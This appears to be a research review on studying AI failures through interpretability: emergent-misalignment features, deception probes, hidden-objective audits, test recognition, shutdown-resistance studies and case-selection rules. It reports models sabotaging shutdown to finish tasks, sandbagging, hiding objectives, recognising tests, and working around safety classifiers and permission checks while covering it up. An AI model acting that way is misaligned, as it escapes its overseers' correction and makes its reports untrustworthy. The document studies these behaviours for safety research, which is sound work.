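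A feature that can cause misconduct is not necessarily the one through which fine-tuning caused it. Intervening on the features that caused the most misconduct in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did not repair the misaligned versions of those models across the three fields.

Different kinds of bad data seem to change a model in much the same way. Soligo, Turner and colleagues concluded in 2025, without using sparse autoencoders, that the internal directions behind emergent misalignment converge whatever the fine-tuning subject. Nadaf measured this convergence in three published model organisms, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme sports. The similarity between their internal changes was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. All three started from the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, so the figure provides little evidence about whether different models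 converge.

### Could the well-behaved model have revealed this?

OpenAI's sparse autoencoder learned its features from ordinary pre-training text, so it already contained the toxic persona feature before anyone compared GPT-4o with a misaligned copy. A researcher without that copy would have had to find the feature among 2.1 million others.

A control experiment by Vetter and colleagues suggests that comparing a model with its misaligned version was not enough by itself to identify features that cause misalignment when strengthened. For each model, they had listed the 200 features that rose most after bad fine-tuning, then chosen those whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as "jailbreak" or "manipulation". When they strengthened randomly chosen features from the same lists in three of the models, the highest misalignment rates averaged between 0.06 and 0.20 per cent, compared with between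 2.2 and 4.6 per cent for the features chosen by description.

The feature descriptions come from the text that activates each feature, so writing them doesn't require a misaligned model. A researcher might have found some of the same features by searching the descriptions alone. Vetter and colleagues did not try this, and even of the features they chose, only a fifth caused emergent misalignment.

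Nadaf started from a well-behaved model, Qwen2.5 14B. The model generated answers under a neutral instruction, then processed the same words twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in activity had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, this gave a subspace of four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional space, and the four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

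Nadaf fixed the choice of subspace before running the tests. Removing the subspace from the model's activity throughout a bad fine-tuning run lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left 27.5 per cent. Adding it to the original model raised the share from zero to 45.4 per cent, and adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

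This is good evidence that the structure existed before the misalignment, but weaker evidence about how the misaligned model works. Removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have blocked that learning itself and not just kept it from generalising to other behaviour. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, misconduct fell by only 36 per cent.

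Two other studies also found that the well-behaved model contains useful information. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could use a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from a well-behaved Llama-3.3-70B and used it to steer a misaligned copy. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the steering method, so at least half remained.

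A researcher could therefore have found much of the relevant structure in the well-behaved model, but probably not by studying how it produces good answers. Nadaf had to choose to compare a reckless speaker with a cautious one, and that choice was much easier once researchers knew about emergent misalignment.

If the persona explanation is right, emergent misalignment looks most like the bad-input relation, because the model would be using its normal mechanism for writing in a character's voice, but with the wrong character. Steering alone can't show this, because adding the right signal would cause misconduct even if a separate mechanism produced it. Researchers would have to show that the same components produce both the cautious and the reckless answers.

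### Probes for deception

A deception probe compares a single model's activity when it is honest and when it is deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a common way of training one in 2025, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers take a true statement and insert it as the model's answer to each of two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive person. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot use the truth of the finished statement. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement.

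Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probes detected concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests with AUCs above 0.96. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, and its AUC averaged only 0.689 across ten deception datasets. Its AUC was 0.984 on a dataset where the prompt openly tells the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on one where the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows.

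The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation between 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the choice of facts. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average score to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because Natarajan and colleagues chose those probes after seeing the scores. Probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The model's activity therefore differs between honest and deceptive answers in each dataset, but the difference is not consistent enough across datasets for one probe to detect it in all of them.

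Deception and the instruction to deceive always occur together in these training examples, as harmfulness and refusal do in a study of successes alone, so the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish the two instructions even when the inserted answers did not state the fact in question and so could not differ in honesty.

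*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier types of probe for this kind of mistake. Models answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both the true and the false answer followed the character's prompt. The third test used separate questions, where the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeyed it. The table gives AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

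| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, with some instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

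Most of the earlier probes scored far below 0.5 on the third test, which suggests that they treated disobedience as dishonesty. The only one to score above 0.5 on that test had scored 0.196 on the first.

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, because they trained it on examples where the truthful answer breaks an instruction. Its score of 0.976 is more impressive, because the training data contained no such characters. They expect that other misleading clues remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

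### The shortage of reliable labels

Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the model is playing a character. They reason that the answer could mislead a user either way. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind focus on the narrower category of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that nobody can test a detector of strategic deception without examples that are clearly strategic or clearly honest, and that researchers don't yet have them.

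A model trained to misbehave can seem to be deceiving users strategically when it has only learned a reflex. Suppose researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may just be responding to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. To find out, a researcher would have to vary what Alice appears to know and see whether the model's answers change.

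The model may also be playing a role. One prompt from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, casts it as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions, such as snapping to attention, as though it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

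A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Gemini was told in a prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise. If Gemini now treats itself as Qwen, its claim to be Qwen is a mistake rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would avoid these problems, but concluded that they mostly don't. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does but doesn't determine what it believes or intends. Researchers can try to train a false belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief, but they have to check whether it holds the belief with the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose much of the evidence that the belief is there.

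Some models write out their intention to deceive, and Smith and colleagues accept this as a good label. But a detector tested only on those cases might miss deception that the model does not write down. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that detectors trained on simple cases work on strategic ones, though they do not claim that such detectors will fail. The poor results in the table don't depend on this argument, since in those tests it was clear which answers were true.

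### Finding a hidden objective

Anthropic's auditing game of 2025 avoided the labelling problem because its researchers had chosen the model's objective. They trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to keep this objective hidden. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Their tools included a sparse autoencoder, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that included harmless decoys, which the Anthropic game lacked. Auditors in that game could not reliably tell models that hid their abilities from ones that did not.

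Success in such a game shows that the tools can find an objective that someone planted in a particular way. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with several tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

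The oracle led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 10.8 per cent when Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into the data for one of the model's normal training stages, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. It was 16.3 per cent for fresh models trained on the answers of models that already had a quirk. The tools generally worked best when they could compare a model with its earlier version, but a released model with a flaw may have no earlier version without it.

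These results suggest that the usual model organisms make interpretability look too easy. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that model organisms can also make it look too hard. They examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. This training had damaged the models' general abilities, leaving their chat quality at 85.7 per cent of the original model's. They trained replacements with a method that did less damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing the rule.

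The same pattern appeared in 19 of the models with harmless quirks. The logit lens revealed a model's quirk more readily when the model had kept more of its general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Researchers therefore cannot correct for artificial training by assuming that every method will do somewhat worse on natural failures.

### The researcher chose the cause

Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, give researchers more failures to study, but those failures may not be representative. When a researcher fine-tunes a model on bad advice and it becomes malicious, this shows that such training can cause malice, but not how often malice in other models has that cause or whether it involves the same features.

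Vetter and colleagues found that the form of the training data matters, too. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. At least part of the effect therefore seems to depend on the artificial format or wording that researchers usually use.

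The consequences for a detector can be large. Suppose that a share *p* of natural failures come from the mechanism the researcher trained in, and that the detector catches a share *s* of these and a share *t* of all other failures. Overall it catches

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *t*.

If *s* is 95 per cent, *p* is 30 per cent and *t* is 10 per cent, the detector catches only 35.5 per cent of natural failures. Experiments on the model organism estimate *s* but give no information about *p* and little about *t*.

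Researchers who use model organisms can reply that they need to choose the cause to check their methods. Marking the teams' answers in Anthropic's auditing game required knowing the hidden objective. With a natural failure, the cause is unknown and even the label may be in doubt, so a plausible but wrong explanation could go unnoticed.

This is a good reason to use model organisms to test methods. It gives weaker support to conclusions about mechanisms, because a method can correctly find a planted persona even if personas don't cause misconduct elsewhere. A single organism is also an unreliable test of a method, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend trying each method on models made in many different ways. That would also make the sample depend less on one researcher's choice of which cause to plant.

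### From instructed to uninstructed deception

Some evidence suggests that findings carry over to failures that nobody deliberately trained in. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also examined a model they had trained to cheat on real coding problems by rewarding it for cheating. The model scored zero on their main test of misconduct, but as a side effect of the training, it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often than before. The toxic persona feature was also more active in it.

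*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1 70B. The prompt either told the model to deceive or gave it a reason to deceive without telling it to. Luikham trained probes on each kind and tested them on both. The table shows their accuracy, with honest and deceptive answers weighted equally.

| Probe trained on | Instructed deception | Uninstructed deception |
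|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89.3% |
| Uninstructed deception | 98.0% | 93.4% |

The probe trained on instructed deception scored 89.3 per cent on uninstructed deception, a surprisingly small drop, but that is the best result from several choices of where in the text to train and apply the probe. Probes that also had to distinguish fabrication from omission transferred badly. The one trained on instructed deception correctly classified only 16.4 per cent of uninstructed fabrications and 39.3 per cent of uninstructed omissions.

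Steering showed that the two kinds of deception also share some causes. Luikham took a direction from instructed fabrication and added it while the model answered the uninstructed prompts. This raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 on a 0–100 scale. Subtracting the direction instead lowered the score to 1.3.

The cases in which no one told the model to lie are still fairly artificial. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, which were designed to encourage lying, and another language model judged which answers were deceptive. Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play and labels therefore apply to these cases too.

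## Misbehaviour found in released models

Some failures appear in released models without anyone planting them. Researchers choose such a case because something went wrong, though in the best-known investigation the first sign of trouble was a perfect score. Like a doctor writing a case report, they can examine the case closely but learn little from it about how common its cause is.

### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

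Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence that it recommends vendors who pay it. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80 it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Models rarely misbehave after writing this.

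Anthropic's researchers could have discarded those responses, but fewer than 20 would have remained. Even if none of these showed misconduct, the true rate of misconduct in such cases could be as high as about 15 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). The model might also have recognised some tests without writing that it had.

The researchers therefore compared the model's internal activity with that of a version from partway through its later training. On the 100 scenarios, activity had increased most in a feature for fake or suspicious content. Features for fiction, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety had also become more active on tests of misconduct.

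They then suppressed these four features, six related ones and four directions, one at a time. To suppress each one, they pushed the model's activity the opposite way at every token. Each direction came from a pair of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and another introducing a real one. The table gives the results on three sets of tests.

| Test | Model called it a test | Misconduct before | Highest misconduct after suppression | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
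|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

All 14 interventions made the model less likely to call the 100 scenarios a test, but only some led to misconduct, mostly at rates of 1 to 5 per cent. Suppressing ten random features with equal strength led to no misconduct, so the misconduct was probably not caused just by disturbing the model. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over older models. The financial-crimes test is some evidence that much of the improvement is real, since the model rarely called that scenario a test and still behaved well.

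The 8 to 9 per cent is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the interventions to make their effects visible, so it is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it takes a situation to be real. The interventions may also have had side effects. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed one direction, the model deleted the files without its usual reasoning about whether to do so. Anthropic suggests the intervention may have impaired that reasoning.

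The researchers also checked whether the features affected behaviour when nobody intervened. They had to use the earlier version of the model, because the final version described too many of the scenarios as tests. The features distinguished good conduct from bad only slightly better than chance in those of the earlier version's 1,000 responses that did not mention a test.

A model that recognises a test may not be trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic found no sign of strategic deception and suspects that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic withheld the full results of a similar set of tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust the results,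 according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog.

A researcher who had collected Sonnet 4.5's 100 good responses as examples of correct behaviour would have mixed responses that depended on the model taking the scenario for a test with responses that did not. The labels accurately described what the model did, but did not establish what it would do elsewhere. The researcher could rerun each scenario while suppressing the model's recognition of tests, then study the responses that changed separately.

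### A model that resisted shutdown

A bad output can be as misleading as a good one about why a model produced it. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism so they can finish a task, which could suggest a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Pro by reading the model's written reasoning and editing its prompts, but did not examine its internal activity.

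The model had to request a series of maths problems and submit the answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately, so looking at a file first counted as a failure. They ran each version of the prompt 1,000 times.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
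| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and told that it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Google DeepMind concludes that the model was unsure which instruction took priority. Editing the prompt to clarify this removed the resistance, which is good evidence for the explanation. The model did not resist in any of 1,000 runs, so the true rate of resistance for that exact prompt is probably below 0.3 per cent. The clarified prompts also worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

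The evidence from the model's reasoning is weaker. In 89 per cent of the runs where the model had been told to allow shutdown but did not comply, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers give no such figure for the runs where it complied. If the question came up just as often in those runs, it would not explain why the model resisted in the others. Geddes described the same problem with studying only the fast-growing countries.

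Palisade's own clearer prompts reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. In more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), found that several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. How often they did so depended on the wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing instructions.

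A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. On this view, the model worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it achieve its goal, and a clear instruction merely outweighed that reasoning. Future models might reason the same way about many other things, and developers cannot write an instruction for each. One of the researchers replied that the goal of finishing a particular task is enough to explain the results, without any general tendency towards self-preservation, though the study does not rule one out.

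The two sides are partly answering different questions. The instructions explain why the model complied with one prompt and resisted with another, but not why it prioritised finishing the task enough to interfere with a shutdown, which worries the commenter more.

### Comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt

In both of these investigations, the researchers changed something and looked for a change in behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead compares good and bad responses that a model gave to the same prompt. Earlier work at OpenAI had found the toxic persona feature by comparing GPT-4o before and after bad fine-tuning. The new method needs only a single model that sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly.

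For each feature, the method estimates how much less likely a response would have been if the feature had been at its average level. If *a* is the model's activity at a token of the prompt, *ā* its average activity over many prompts, and *d* the feature's direction, the score is

−(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*),

where *g* describes how small changes in the activity would change the response's loss, a measure of how unlikely the response is. A high score means that the feature was unusually active and made the response more likely. The researchers averaged the score over the prompt, then subtracted the good response's score from the bad one's.

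The model's activity while processing the prompt is the same in both runs because the prompt is the same, and only *g* differs between the two responses. The score therefore helps explain why a bad response to that prompt was likely, but not why one run went badly and the other well, since the model chooses its words partly at random.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two models. They used 35 pairs of responses from a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from one that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs inappropriately. The same feature scored highest for both models. It is associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and strengthening it in well-behaved models raised misalignment by 53 per cent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 per cent. In both studies, more features could change the behaviour among the 100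 highest-scoring than among the 100 whose activity differed most between a misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

Neither case is clearly a failure in a released model, because the first model was a model organism and the researchers do not identify the second. They also used only prompts that produced both good and bad responses, so the results may not apply to prompts on which the model always misbehaves. The method could still help with released models, because it does not require an earlier version without the flaw.

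### CHIVE: explaining unexpected behaviour

All these investigations began with a behaviour that someone had already noticed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for such behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

1. A target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 per cent of the time.
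3. An AI agent looks for the cause by running 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. An independent judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code that included a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

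The researchers then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. They gave a language model, the predictor, one of the target model's responses and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The test used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15.

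Some predictors could also use a tool that reads the target model's activity. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activity; a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe the activity in ordinary language; and a sparse autoencoder with a description of each feature. The table gives the predictors' AUCs on 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
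|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and allowing more tool use made little difference.

The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that changed the behaviour (about 68 more mistakes) and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that did not (about 43 fewer). The tool mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect.

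In one case, Gemma had to look up information about a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma used "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Descriptions of this kind often mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect.

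All three tools had previously helped auditors investigate models with planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours were easier to investigate because they often appear in the model's activity as something absent from the prompt. For instance, a model trained to keep a word secret may represent that word when nobody has mentioned it. The cause of a natural behaviour is more often in the prompt, which the predictor already has.

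This is good evidence that success with planted behaviour does not guarantee success with natural behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether tools developed on correct answers work on errors. CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour, which need not be wrong, and the researchers do not report results for failures separately. Splitting the same experiments into failures and harmless surprises would show whether the tools do worse on failures.

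The study also tested only tools that read activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. Much of the work on circuits depends on such interventions, so the study's results are not evidence against that work. The results also cover only fairly common behaviours whose causes a simple edit can isolate.

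### What the 2026 system cards add

Developers most need interpretability when they cannot find the cause of misbehaviour by editing a prompt. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The card's interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on the model covering up that it had worked around its permissions or had gained access to the right answer.

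Awareness rules out the explanation that the model did not register the action as forbidden, but it does not explain why the model went ahead. The same signal might be just as strong when the model considers a forbidden action but does not take it. Researchers would need to compare both kinds of case to find out whether awareness distinguishes misconduct from good conduct, as they did with harmful requests that models refused and those they answered.

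Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom work at Anthropic, make a related criticism of such reports. A statement that a model considered its action legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it considered the action wrong. Their results suggest that reading the model's activity gives limited evidence for that kind of claim. They also point out that most case studies in system cards do not compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone. They still think the tools can be useful, partly because the misconduct in system cards is more sophisticated than most of the behaviour in their test and may leave clearer internal signs.

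Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives a rate of misbehaviour, which case reports usually lack. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with permission checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, always to finish the user's task. The figure excludes anything the monitoring missed.

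A failure this rare would almost never appear in a study like CHIVE. If it occurred in 0.01 per cent of responses to a prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 responses would be 0.3 per cent. Researchers therefore have to find such cases through monitoring, so they will learn most about the kinds that monitors are good at catching.

### Starting from important behaviour

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to seek a complete account of how neural networks compute. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team explains why it now starts from behaviour that matters for safety in current models. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading a model's reasoning, and measures progress on a proxy task, a test with a clear result that stands in for the real goal. One of the paper's examples is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an undesired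 behaviour, which is close to what CHIVE tests.

The team's two main reasons are that it was disappointed by progress towards complete explanations, and that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how accurately they reproduce a model's activity, and thinks it would have learned more by testing whether they helped with a task. For example, it had expected probes built on these autoencoders to work better on new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

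Google DeepMind also holds research on tiny models such as GPT-2 small, and on model organisms, to a higher standard, because their quirks may not occur in the most advanced models. Starting from a real failure avoids the main problem with studying only successes. But the failures that attract attention may be unusual, as Collier and Mahoney warned about extreme cases in politics. Proxy tasks can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a test by detecting explicit admissions but misses strategic deception.

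The Sonnet 4.5 investigation is the team's leading example of the pragmatic approach, but the team describes it in stronger terms than Anthropic's evidence supports. They write that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass, whereas Anthropic found no evidence of a motive to fool evaluators. They also argue that partial understanding was enough. It was enough to show that the perfect score was unreliable, but estimating how the model would behave in real situations would require a better understanding of what else the interventions changed.

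Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did that work, puts less emphasis on proxy tasks. According to Google DeepMind, he finds them useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments began because the researchers were curious about what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a situation as real. Choosing interventions because they increased misconduct would have made the result useless as a measurement. Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's approach has worked unusually well, but thinks this depends partly on his team's good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. It also does not rule out that the more ambitious aim of fully explaining how models work could succeed with enough time and investment.

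## Rules for choosing cases in comparative politics, applied to models

Researchers can run a model on millions of prompts but examine only a few responses in detail, so they have to choose which ones. Political scientists face the same choice with countries, wars and revolutions, and have written rules for making it. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to apply these rules to language models, so using them to choose prompts and responses is still a proposal. Some experiments on models happen to follow individual rules, but nobody has tested whether the rules as a whole help to explain failures.

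### Seven types of case

Seawright and Gerring (2008) give a widely used list of techniques in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*. *Selecting cases for comparative sequential analysis* mentions another scheme, with five types and eighteen subtypes. In Seawright and Gerring's example, they fit a curve that predicts a country's democracy score from its income per head, then sort countries by how they relate to the curve and to each other.

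Suppose a researcher wants to know why a chat model sometimes answers harmful requests. Each case is one request and the model's response. The outcome is a refusal score, which is above zero when the chat model is more likely to refuse than to answer. A simple statistical model predicts this score from how openly harmful the request is.

| Type | Definition | Good for | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
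| Typical | Close to the statistical model's prediction | Finding out how the cause produces the outcome | An openly harmful request that the model refuses about as firmly as predicted |
| Diverse | Two or more cases that cover the range of causes, outcomes or combinations of them | Seeing the full variation | One harmful and one harmless request that the model refuses, and one of each that it answers |
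| Extreme | Far from the average on the cause or the outcome | Open-ended search for explanations | The request with the lowest refusal score |
| Deviant | Far from the statistical model's prediction | Finding a missing cause | An openly harmful request that the model answers |
| Influential | Has an unusually large effect on the statistical model's estimates | Checking whether a few cases produce the overall result | A batch of requests with the same odd phrase, without which openness would not predict refusal |
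| Most similar | Alike in background but different in the suspected cause | Finding or testing a cause | Two requests for the lethal dose of a drug, identical except that one user claims to be a nurse |
| Most different | Alike in the suspected cause and the outcome but in little else | Ruling out necessary causes | A request for malware in English and one for poison in Welsh, both presented as fiction, both of which the model answers |

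Extreme and deviant cases are easy to confuse. If *y* is the outcome, Seawright and Gerring measure the two properties as

extremeness = |*y* − average *y*| / standard deviation of *y*

deviantness = |*y* − predicted *y*|.

The democracy scores run from −10 to 10, with an average of 2.76 and a standard deviation of 6.92. Qatar and Saudi Arabia are the most extreme countries, as their scores of −10 are 1.84 standard deviations below the average. The most deviant countries include Singapore and Cuba, which were much less democratic than expected from their incomes.

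In the refusal study, suppose the average score is 4, and the statistical model predicts 8 for an openly harmful request and 2 for a veiled one. If the open request scores −1 and the veiled one scores −4, the veiled request is more extreme because its score is further from the average. The open request is more deviant because it scores 9 points below its prediction, compared with 6 for the veiled one. A researcher who wanted the worst failure would choose the veiled request, but the open one is a better clue to what the statistical model leaves out.

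Choosing an extreme case looks like the selection on the outcome that Geddes criticised. Seawright and Gerring defend it on the conditions that the researcher compares the case with the full set of cases and uses the study to search for explanations, not to test one. A report that described only a model's most alarming output would meet neither condition.

A case can also look deviant because of a mistake in the data. In the teaching slides *IQMR 2025 Day 1 Session 3* (2025), Seawright rates deviant cases and cases with extreme outcomes as good for finding errors in how researchers measured the outcome. With a language model, this means checking that a response was labelled correctly before looking for a mechanism. On the indirect object task, a response that begins with "the" may count as an error even though it is good English.

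### Fitting a statistical model first

In 2005, the political scientist Evan Lieberman proposed nested analysis, a way to combine these choices. The researcher fits a statistical model to many cases, then studies a few of them closely. Cases that fit the model help show how the cause produces the outcome. Humphreys and Jacobs explain in *Case Selection*, a chapter of their textbook *Integrated Inferences*, that cases that don't fit are usually more useful for building a new theory. If close study reveals a new factor, the researcher adds it to the model and checks which cases still don't fit.

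Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data on GPT-2 small show how adding a variable could change which cases are deviant. GPT-2 small failed on about 61 of 300 indirect object prompts. Without any other information, the best prediction for each prompt is a 20 per cent chance of failure. But 42 of the failures were among the 45 prompts that contained "the keys". A statistical model that includes the presence of that phrase as a variable predicts a 93 per cent chance of failure on those 45 prompts and about 7 per cent on the other 255. Failures on prompts with "the keys" are then typical, and the deviant cases are the three successes with the phrase and the 19 or so failures without it.

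The better prediction can guide further study, though it does not explain the failures. A researcher could patch activity from one of the three successes into a similar failure, and study the other 19 failures separately in case they have a different cause.

A typical case may lie close to the prediction only by coincidence, as Hertog (2021) points out in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*. Suppose that extra schooling usually adds 3 points to a country's economic growth. In one country it adds only 1, because academic training has displaced a productive tradition of craftsmanship, but good weather adds another 2. The country looks typical, yet a researcher who studies it will find little sign of the usual mechanism.

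Hertog recommends testing a proposed mechanism on cases where the outcome is stronger than predicted, because the mechanism is more likely to be at work there. This reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk of missing it. He also favours comparing pairs of cases. The underlying problem is that nobody can observe how much the same country would have grown with less schooling.

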